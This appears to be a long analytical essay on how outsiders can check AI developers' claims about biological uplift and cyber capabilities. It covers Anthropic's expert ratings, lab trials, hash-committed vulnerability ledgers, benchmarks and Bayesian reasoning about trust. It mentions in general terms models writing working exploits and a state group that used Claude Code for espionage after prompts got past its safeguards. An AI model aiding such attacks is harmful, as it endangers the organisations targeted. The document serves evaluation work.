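Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends more on expert opinion of the model than on scores. The company asked biology and chemistry specialists to work out catastrophic scenarios with the model, mostly using an earlier version without safeguards. The specialists then rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Anthropic published the scale and the individual ratings, not just a summary of opinions, but kept the scenarios private.

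The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. According to the company, reviewers also said that the model rarely had a new idea and that its first plans were too optimistic. They found that some of its figures were guesses and that it made errors of scale, which users without the right knowledge carried forward.

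These ratings fit Anthropic's conclusion, but an outsider would want to know why one of the three chemists got nothing from a model that the other two thought expert. That chemist may have set harder problems, known less about how to question a model, or marked more strictly. With only three ratings, one unusual reviewer can greatly affect the overall result.

A 16-hour exercise run by the Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, points the other way. Teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists, three had general microbiologists, and every team had someone skilled at using the model. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task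 would have been impossible without the model.

CB-2 is about whether a model can replace scarce expertise, so the near tie should worry readers somewhat. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both interpret the result to mean that generalists largely closed the gap in this scenario, while specialists kept a modest edge in spotting technical details. But a doctorate in plant disease does not make someone one of the few leading specialists CB-2 refers to, and planning a defence on paper leaves out production and testing. Anthropic was probably right not to treat the exercise as decisive. Still, it published a result that weakens its own case, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

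In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but found the support thin. They suspected that Anthropic had consulted fewer than ten experts. They also questioned an automated test in which the model designs RNA sequences and competes with 57 people from the field. Each person had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer use and a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with more.

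The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological evidence, although it gave outside evaluators a version of the model to test for other risks. The reviewers could criticise the design of the tests and the number of experts, but they could not tell whether the experts' scenarios were any good, so they wanted an outside body with access to the private material to report its conclusions.

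### A checklist for omissions

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes gaps like these easier to spot. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups. The table sets these criteria beside the part of the GPT-6 Astra card that covers the High tests.

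| Group | What a report should give | GPT-6 Astra, High tests |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test bears on, the result that would rule it in or out, a sample question | Threat model and lines given, no sample question |
| Test construction | Number and type of questions, how the makers set the marking criteria, who or what marks the answers | Number, type and authors given, but not how OpenAI marked short answers |
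| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, techniques for drawing out ability | Effect of refusals given, techniques only in general terms |
| Performance | Typical scores, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | Scores given with and without the correction for refusals |
| Baseline | How people or other tools did, and who the people were | Given for three tests, without the number of experts for the fourth |
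| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, what would have shown it to be false, disagreements among reviewers, time allowed for review | Conclusion given, but not the results that would have reversed it |

Reed and colleagues applied the standard's rule for hazardous details when they scored the three reports from spring 2025. They counted a criterion as met if the company had withheld information as sensitive but included a statement from an independent body that had seen it. A company with a real hazard can therefore withhold the details this way without losing a mark, though it still loses one for an unexplained gap.

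For most tests, two authors scored each report separately. All three then settled their differences and sent the results to the companies for comment. The best-reported test in OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's best, for Claude Opus 4, met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, met 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation.

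Some of the remedies take almost no effort. The Claude Opus 4 report described one private test only as 33 questions on biological weapons knowledge, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan and reason. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single redacted example, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study.

These scores describe reports from early 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time, and the OpenAI and Anthropic cards of September 2026 contain much that a reader can use. But a high score would not show that a finding is true, because STREAM measures how well a company describes its tests, and a company could describe a poor test perfectly.

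### A laboratory trial that anyone can read

Benchmarks and expert panels do not show whether a chatbot would help a novice do lab work. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the available research and found it young, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. They concluded that it did not show an immediate risk from the models of the time. Much of the evidence then consisted of written answers and plans, as in OpenAI's 2024 study of people using GPT-4.

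In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial run in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards.

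In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, or roughly four people against five. Because these numbers are so small, a standard calculation puts the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's anywhere between about 0.2 and 2.8. The result is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase in the completion rate, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

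The individual tasks gave more information, because far more people succeeded at them. The AI group did better on four of the five, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing the results, and the interval includes both no effect and a lower chance of success with AI. AI probably gave a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

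By comparison, novices with AI in the March 2026 trial were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge questions. The gain was large on written questions and small or absent in laboratory work. A developer that reports only a written trial may therefore be overstating the practical danger, at least for people with no laboratory experience.

The trial is weaker evidence about current models. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in spring 2025, scored 44% on the recommended version of the Virology Capabilities Test, while Astra scores about 56% without any correction for refusals. Models have also become better at carrying out long tasks with little supervision. These improvements might make them more helpful in the laboratory. But the mid-2025 models already scored well above the average expert on this test and did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, so the higher score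 alone is weak evidence of more uplift. Only another laboratory trial would settle whether current models provide more. OpenAI includes earlier laboratory studies in its evidence on Astra but does not give their results alongside the test scores. It says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

Even the results of a new trial could be disputed. Ho and Berg point out that a laboratory study can overstate the danger if its task is too simple, or if it provides equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. It can also understate the danger, because real attackers may have more time and stronger motives than volunteers. But if a trial is published openly, anyone can examine these choices, and another team could repeat it with a newer model.

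Peppin and colleagues' complaint that the evidence is thin and opaque is therefore weaker than it was. There is now a proper trial, and the best cards give scores, expert baselines and reasons. The models have also changed enough that the two leading developers treat them as able to help novices. But neither company has shown that a novice can complete the work, and in the one open trial, novices with AI completed it no more often than novices without it.

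### Cases and transcripts at second hand

Anthropic's September 2026 announcement about the scientists it had blocked described five cases of worrying use. An outsider can check very little of this. Readers do not know how many biology users the company examined, so they cannot work out how common such cases are. Research on dangerous pathogens also serves vaccines and treatments, so the same questions might come from a weapons programme or an ordinary laboratory. Anthropic had the conversations and decided what they meant. A reader can reasonably accept that the company was troubled enough by what it saw to act, but should be more cautious about the scientists' intentions. An institute that had employed one of the scientists, or a government with other information about them, could test the claim much better.

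The chatbot transcripts that scientists showed the New York Times in April 2026 have a different weakness. The exchanges were the scientists' own, so reporters could read what the models had written without relying on the developers. The newspaper's readers could not look up the full exchanges, so they depended on its selection and on the scientists' view of how dangerous the answers were. The companies' reply also reached them through the newspaper, and they could not check it either.

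A transcript can show that a model gave a certain answer once. To judge how much that matters, a reader would also need the model version, the number of attempts, and an independent opinion on whether the answer was correct and whether it was already easy to find. Who asked the questions also matters. Anthropic asked staff with science degrees to test Mythos 5.1, and they found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful answers. A transcript from an experienced biologist is therefore better evidence of what a model knows than of what a novice could get from it.

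## What can an outsider check in a cyber finding before the flaws are public?

A cyber finding should be easier to check than a biological one, because anyone who has a program's source code can test a reported flaw once they know where it is. Under coordinated disclosure, though, only the finder and the code's maintainers know that at first. Until the flaw is public, outsiders have counts, summaries and whatever the finder can prove without giving the flaw away. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good case to study because many people have since tried to check the company's account of it.

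### What Anthropic claimed in April

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's technical account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that the model could find zero-days, flaws nobody had known about, in every major operating system and web browser, and that it could write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. They also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for a remote attack overnight and had a working one by morning. The team reported finding thousands more flaws of high or critical severity.

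Outsiders could check very little. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues did not describe them and often did not name the software. Outsiders could not run the model either. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important software before similar models became common, and in June offered places to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic may have had two reasons for restricting access. The company cited the danger of misuse, while Financial Times sources cited in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said that it was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

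The public could examine a few flaws that Anthropic was free to describe. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, although the researchers thought an attacker would struggle to do much with it. Programmers can read the faulty code and see that these bugs are real and hard to spot. But Anthropic picked the examples, so they are weak evidence about the thousands it did not describe.

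Glasswing partners could check more because they were looking at their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. These companies would recognise a false alarm in their own code. But Anthropic chose them as partners, and they were at first expected to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the rules so that partners could share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

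### Sealing a finding with a hash

Carlini and colleagues published hash commitments for some of the flaws they could not describe. A hash commitment is a short code computed from a secret document. Once the owner releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the code.

Suppose a researcher discovers on 7 April that the side door of a library does not lock. Telling everyone would help burglars, but if she says nothing, nobody will have reason to believe in July that she knew in April. So she writes down SIDE DOOR, replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet and adds up the numbers. SIDE comes to 37 and DOOR to 52, so she pins the total, 89, to a public noticeboard. In July the library mends the lock and she publishes the words. Anyone can redo the sum and get 89. If she claimed to have written BACK DOOR, the sum would be 69 and the lie would be obvious.

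Adding up letters makes a bad code, because MAIN DOOR also comes to 89. She could switch to that phrase if the main door turned out to be the broken one. A burglar could also try likely phrases until one gave 89. Anthropic instead uses SHA-3, a standard hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-3 code, or to work back from the code to a long report.

When Anthropic releases a document and the code matches, an outsider knows only that the document existed by the day the code became public and that nobody has altered it since. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Until the company releases them, a reader can conclude from the 15 codes in the appendix to their account only that Anthropic had 15 files.

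After the release, a programmer can run the attack to see whether the flaw is real and how much damage it does, but outsiders still have to trust the claim that the model found it unaided. Since May, Anthropic has kept a public ledger with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report to a maintainer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hashed document, including the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. It does not list any record of the model's run or of help from people, so a document about a flaw that an engineer found by hand could have the same form.

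Anthropic (2026) also warns beside the ledger that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. In the library story, the researcher would be writing "7 April" next to a number she pinned up in June. This matters because the company did not update the ledger for months after launching it on 22 May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that Anthropic added the missing findings all at once late in the summer. An outsider who wants a firm date should use the oldest copy of the ledger saved by someone other than Anthropic.

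Someone could also abuse hash commitments by sealing a thousand guesses and later opening only the correct ones. The ledger offers some protection because Anthropic says it never removes a hash and labels withdrawn entries. The security firm VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that, of the 7,349 entries in November, Anthropic had withdrawn 419 and marked roughly 1,654 as duplicates. Not every withdrawal indicates a mistake, because editing a finding's details also produces a new hash and retires the old one.

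### Reading the ledger's numbers

Along with the ledger, Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. The table gives the totals for 2 November 2026.

| Step | Findings | What the number establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | The models suspected this many flaws | Whether any particular one is real |
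| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | A specialist outside Anthropic examined the finding | What the specialist concluded |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | The specialist judged the bug real | Whether it was new or worth fixing |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The people who know the code have the details | Whether they agree |
| Patched | 629 | A maintainer changed the code | How serious the flaw was, and whether users have installed the fix |

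Not all findings went through the steps in the table in order. Only 1,862 of the reports went out after an outside firm had checked them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request, and notes that these may contain false positives. Most of the findings that the firms confirmed have not yet been sent, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. The six firms have reputations to protect, but they work for Anthropic under contract, so maintainers are more independent. Maintainers have replied in some form to 3,635 of the reports.

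A patch is the best evidence in the table, because maintainers are often volunteers with too much to do and no stake in Anthropic's reputation. The number of patches will rise as they work through their queues. But a patch does not prove that Anthropic found the bug first. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noted in June that some fixes were older than Anthropic's reports, so the maintainers may have found those bugs themselves or heard about them from someone else. VulnCheck found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed in November, about a third of the 629 patches in Anthropic's total. An outsider can trace those 217 to individual entries but has to take the rest on trust.

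### Why 94.2% does not carry over

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. There are several reasons not to apply that rate to the 31,590 candidates they have not reviewed and conclude that there are almost 30,000 more real flaws.

Anthropic sends the most serious findings to the firms first, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. In May, Claude had rated 27% of all candidates high or critical. Among the 1,868 ledger findings for which Anthropic compares its own rating with a firm's, the share was 77%. The unreviewed findings must therefore include many more that Claude rated as minor, and the firms' record is weak evidence of how many of those are real.

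In late October, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its findings to maintainers without human review. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that early on 5 November they received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which Anthropic had rated low severity and one medium. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that they had reviewed 34 by the next day. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were genuine but of low severity.

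This is one project, and it has been examined unusually closely, so its rate is not a reliable guide to the other candidates either. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, does not know which model the scanner uses. Some or all of the 19 may have described real bugs that do not endanger anyone's security. In October, in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) had called the AI-made reports he receives "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Still, the result shows that the rate can be high among selected, serious findings and much lower elsewhere.

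Anthropic's definition of a true positive is also broad. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. That is reasonable for measuring whether the model reports bugs that don't exist, but poor for measuring how many new dangers it has found. The number of candidates may also overstate the number of separate flaws, since Anthropic has already removed many duplicates.

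Reviewers have confirmed that the bugs are real more often than they have confirmed the model's severity ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed reports, and suggested that, if this held, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws. By May, the contractors had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

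Anthropic's November figure for exact agreement, 88.0%, is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because it covers only findings on the ledger. A bug that a firm rejected or thought trivial would presumably seldom get there. Even on the ledger, the firms accepted the model's highest rating in only 170 of 302 cases and moved most of the others down one level, to "high". The overall agreement looks good because the model rated most findings on the ledger "high", and the firms nearly always accepted that rating.

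### Waiting for the deadline

Hashes and totals matter less once Anthropic publishes the details. For flaws it reports before 2027, it normally aims to do this within 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the wait to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest.

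Outsiders can test the earlier evidence against the published details, so it matters whether Anthropic keeps to its own timetable for publishing them. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day mark without disclosure and 168 that would reach it within a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported in November that Anthropic was giving maintainers a further 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue. The policy allows exceptions, and a delay may well protect users whose software has no fix yet, but it also delays the outside check. The new deadlines will not cover findings without human review, such as those from OSS Scanner, so the least reliable findings may have no publication date.

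### Could other models have found the same flaws?

Anthropic's decision to restrict the model made most sense if other models could not do the same things. AISLE, a startup that does its own AI bug-hunting and therefore has an interest in the answer, tested this soon after the announcement. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave the code from Anthropic's public examples to a range of models, including small ones that anyone can download. According to The Decoder, all eight models he tried on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system spotted it. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens to run.

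It is fair to object that AISLE had already done the hard part by giving the models the function that contained the flaw. Someone looking for unknown bugs has to work out where to look in a huge body of code. But Anthropic gave its own model some help of this kind. Its researchers had Claude rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain bugs, then set a separate copy to work on each file. A copy that got the right file still had to find the function.

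AISLE published a more damaging result itself. Fort later showed the models the fixed FreeBSD code. Only one model reliably recognised that it was now safe, and another did so some of the time. Three others invented reasons in every run why it was still vulnerable. A model that calls both the broken and the repaired code dangerous has not found anything. A cheap model could scan every file in a project, but people would then have to sort through the false alarms. Fort similarly concludes that the system for checking and sorting results matters more than the model.

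Other results were mixed. One freely available model worked out the whole OpenBSD attack in a single run, while another classified the same code as safe. A second security company, Vidoc, ran two commercial models in an ordinary coding agent. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. These models could probably have found some of Anthropic's showcase bugs, but the tests do not show how many they would have found searching from scratch.

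Curl was a fairer test of the search because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined the code. The model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl, so there may have been little left to find. The result is good evidence that older tools had matched Mythos Preview on one hard target, but weaker evidence about ordinary software that nobody had scanned.

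Epoch AI also found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more high and critical flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. This jump just after Mythos Preview's release may not show that the model is much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for using it, and earlier models might have produced a similar jump with the same funding. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview and earlier models are all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

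### Turning a flaw into an attack

Exploit writing is easier to test publicly because testers can use flaws that maintainers have already fixed, which don't need to be kept secret. But a model may remember a published solution, and Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to existing walkthroughs in a few cases.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model succeeded 181 times. According to a footnote, the test copy lacked some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which normally keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The result therefore compares the models but doesn't measure how often Mythos Preview could break into a real browser.

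Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called just as good, was two or three months ahead. Epoch found that some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which did score about the same. Glasswing partners received a stronger version, which UK AISI also tested. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated by then.

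Epoch's index is a more independent check than anything Anthropic published, although several of its numbers come from the developers' own system cards, and Anthropic supported the development of two of the newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. For ExploitBench, Epoch could use the full published runs of every other model, but it had only the summary results on the benchmark's website for the partners' version of Mythos Preview. Someone who suspected cheating in a particular attempt therefore couldn't investigate it for this model, as they could for the others. These limits don't make the jump doubtful, since it appears across several tests from different makers.

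Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks, more than its skill at finding them. The outside evidence is strongest on the skill at building attacks, which also mattered most to the decision to restrict access.

### Which early doubts held up

The doubt that held up best was whether only Mythos Preview could find such flaws. Other models could already find many flaws, and Anthropic now agrees. When it shortened its deadlines in November, it said that a bug one model could find was increasingly likely to be found by another. The suspicion that Mythos Preview was no better than its rivals overall did not hold up, because the version that partners received was clearly better at writing exploits.

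Critics were partly right about the numbers. Most of the reviewed findings were real bugs, so it was wrong to assume that the thousands of flaws were imaginary. But reviewers found them less serious than the April account suggested, and five in six candidates have still had no outside review. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of this year's publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of Anthropic's reports have not yet led to a patch or a catalogue entry, and a programme that tells maintainers about flaws before attackers find them aims for few to be exploited.

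### The missing evidence of an attack

Anthropic had faced a different complaint in November 2025, when it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The report described the attackers' methods in general terms but left out indicators of compromise (the network addresses, domain names and file hashes that security teams compare with their own records). It also included no logs from which a reader could judge how much the model had done by itself. Critics in the security industry asked for both. Without the indicators, other companies could not search their systems for the same intruders, and researchers could not compare the campaign with groups they already knew. Anthropic said that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some of this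 information may have reached the people who needed it privately. It also had a fair reason to withhold the prompts that got past its safeguards, since others could copy them. That reason hardly applies to the indicators, which security companies routinely publish because they help defenders far more than attackers.

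## How much should a developer's unchecked claim change an outsider's mind?

Most readers of Anthropic's espionage report had no logs or indicators to check, so they could only decide how far to believe the company. They face the same decision when a developer describes a private biological test or an undisclosed software flaw. Rejecting every such claim would waste information, because a claim can make something more likely without proving it. How much more likely depends mainly on how often the developer would make the same claim if it were false.

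### Believing on someone else's evidence

Most of what anyone believes rests on evidence that other people hold. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gave the example of his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer, for which he did not have the evidence. He argued that such a belief is rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good evidence. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

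A chain of trust in a developer's claim has to end with someone who has the evidence. A newspaper that repeats the claim adds nothing to the case for it, and neither do the readers who believe the newspaper.

Hardwig thought that laypeople should usually defer to experts, and that anyone who insisted on judging everything alone would end up with worse beliefs. He made an exception for experts who have an interest in the outcome, or who are lying or protecting their colleagues. He wrote that these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test each other's arguments and detect a colleague's bias. Experts can't do this when the evidence is withheld. A university virologist is trained to judge a developer's private test, but if she can't see it, she is in much the same position as any other reader. Outsiders therefore have less reason to defer to a developer's private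 finding than to an ordinary published result, even if equally able people produced both.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could sensibly choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help. All five apply to AI developers, though some are much more useful than others.

A layperson often can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true. Goldman thought it was still worth watching how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, although a practised debater can give the same impression. AI developers seldom debate their critics in public, but readers can check whether a company's next system card addresses objections to the last one, such as the complaint that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its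 chemical and biological evidence.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they all got their opinion from the same source. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a hundred followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Sceptics can also mistake repeated evidence for independent evidence. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport collected evidence that small, cheap models could find the same flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. He listed a report by the head of Hugging Face, an AI company, and an experiment by AISLE's founder. A reader commented that the head of Hugging Face had only been quoting the AISLE experiment, in which case Newport counted one test twice.

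*Ratings by other experts* include degrees and professional positions. For a developer, they might also include the marks that Reed and colleagues gave to model reports. A high mark shows that the company explained itself carefully, not that its conclusions are true.

An expert's interests are often easy to find out. If one of two experts has a reason to mislead and nothing else separates them, Goldman thinks a layperson is justified in trusting the other. This test is harder to apply to an AI developer, which may have reasons to exaggerate a danger as well as to hide it.

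Goldman suspected that experts' track records might be the best evidence for judging them. Non-experts can use these records because some answers become easy to check with time. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Cyber claims often become checkable in the same way. Within months, outsiders could compare parts of Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview with the published flaws. Biological claims rarely become checkable, because nobody is going to attempt an attack to see whether the model would have helped. Developers therefore have the thinnest track record in biology, where outsiders most need one.

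*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that philosophers should give up Goldman's novice/expert problem, while agreeing with him that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert question for themselves. Even if philosophers do give it up, customers and voters still have to decide how seriously to take a company's warning, and it is better for them to state a rough estimate openly than to keep it hidden.

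### A worked example

Probability theory offers a way to make such an estimate. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model gives serious uplift. The developer then says it "cannot rule it out". The outsider guesses that developers say this for 90% of models that give serious uplift and 45% of those that don't, because a cautious company will often say it about a harmless model.

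Of 1,000 such models, about 200 would give serious uplift, and developers would issue the warning for 180 of them. They would also issue it for 360 of the 800 models that do not give serious uplift. Of the 540 models with a warning, 180 would give serious uplift, so the warning raises the outsider's estimate from 20% to 33%.

The likelihood ratio determines how much the statement should change the outsider's mind. It is how many times more likely the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.9 divided by 0.45, or 2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4. The table shows what happens when the outsider then hears from someone else.

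| What the outsider hears | Chance of hearing it if uplift is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: "cannot rule it out" | 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
| Then a separate tester finds uplift | 80% | 10% | 8 | 80% |
| Or the separate tester finds none | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 10% |
| Or a reviewer rereads the developer's data and agrees | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 37.5% |

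The separate tester's report changes the estimate far more than the developer's claim did, in either direction, because the tester would seldom report uplift that was not there. The reviewer's opinion hardly changes it. A reviewer who only rereads the developer's data can catch a bad argument or an arithmetic error. But if the data are wrong because the developer's testers asked the wrong questions, the reviewer will probably agree with a false conclusion almost as readily as with a true one.

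Goldman proves that a second expert's agreement with a first adds no evidence for a claim if the second is exactly as likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. The agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, however distinguished the second expert is. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, the second expert needs some way of noticing a falsehood that the first one missed, such as a separate experiment or a serious search for objections that the first never considered.

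The figures of 80% and 10% also assume that the tester's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. SecureBio's check of GPT-6 Astra's virology score does not meet this condition because it used the same questions as OpenAI's test.

The estimate also depends on how often developers give the warning for harmless models. If they gave it for 80% of those models instead of 45%, the warning would raise the outsider's estimate only from 20% to 22%. Biology may be close to this case. OpenAI gave roughly this warning as its reason for treating ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra as High, and outsiders learn little about any particular model when a company says the same thing about one major model after another.

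A developer's claim that its model falls short of providing uplift can change the estimate more. If the developer always says either this or that it cannot rule uplift out, then on the original figures it would say "falls short" for 10% of dangerous models and 55% of harmless ones. Hearing that would cut the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 4%. But a company that wants to release its model may be too easily satisfied by its own tests. If it would say "falls short" for 40% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones, the estimate falls only to 12.5%.

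Nobody knows the true rates, so outsiders have to guess them from what a developer gains by making the claim, how it has acted on the claim, and how similar claims have turned out elsewhere.

### What silence says about a seller

Sometimes a developer makes no claim at all, and the outsider has to decide what the silence means. The standard answer comes from two economists, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, who concluded that buyers should normally take a seller's silence as a bad sign.

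Used cars illustrate the reasoning. Suppose every car has an inspector's report with a score from 0 to 100, and the scores are evenly spread. A seller can hide the report but can't forge it. If buyers assume that a car with a hidden report scores 50, the average, sellers with scores above 50 will show their reports. The remaining cars average only 25, so buyers lower their offers for them. Sellers with scores above 25 then do better by showing their reports, which lowers the average again. This continues until only the worst cars have hidden reports, and buyers are right to assume the worst about them.

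Milgrom's version makes strong assumptions. The salesman can keep quiet but cannot lie, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids it. Telling the buyer costs nothing, and the buyer knows when the salesman is holding something back. None of this holds reliably for a system card. Readers usually can't check the figures, and unless the developer lists every test it ran, they don't know which ones are missing.

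Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sometimes withhold information such as their forecasts of annual earnings. In his model, investors cannot be sure that the manager has any news to report. In the car example, suppose half the cars have never been inspected and that these are of average quality. A buyer can't tell an uninspected car from one whose seller is hiding a bad report. The process now stops early, at a score of about 41. Sellers with higher scores show them and those with lower scores hide among the uninspected cars, so buyers value a car without a report at about 41. If only one car in ten were uninspected, they would value it at about 24. Silence still counts against the seller, but it counts less when innocent explanations are more common.

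AI developers can have an innocent reason to withhold a finding, because publishing it could be dangerous. A company that has found something dangerous and a company that ran a careless test may both publish nothing, so an outsider who always assumed the worst would punish the responsible company along with the careless one.

Uninspected cars are no worse than average, but under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme developers publish less when a result is more alarming. Withholding details in line with the scheme is therefore a sign that the model is dangerous, though not that the developer is dishonest. Withholding a reassuring result is more suspicious, because publishing it would be less hazardous.

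Outsiders can follow Milgrom's rule and assume the worst when a developer omits details that would be safe to publish, such as the number of questions or the score that would have counted as a failure. STREAM's checklist helps readers notice such omissions. If a law required companies to report bad news, and outsiders could count on the company to obey it, silence would be mildly reassuring.

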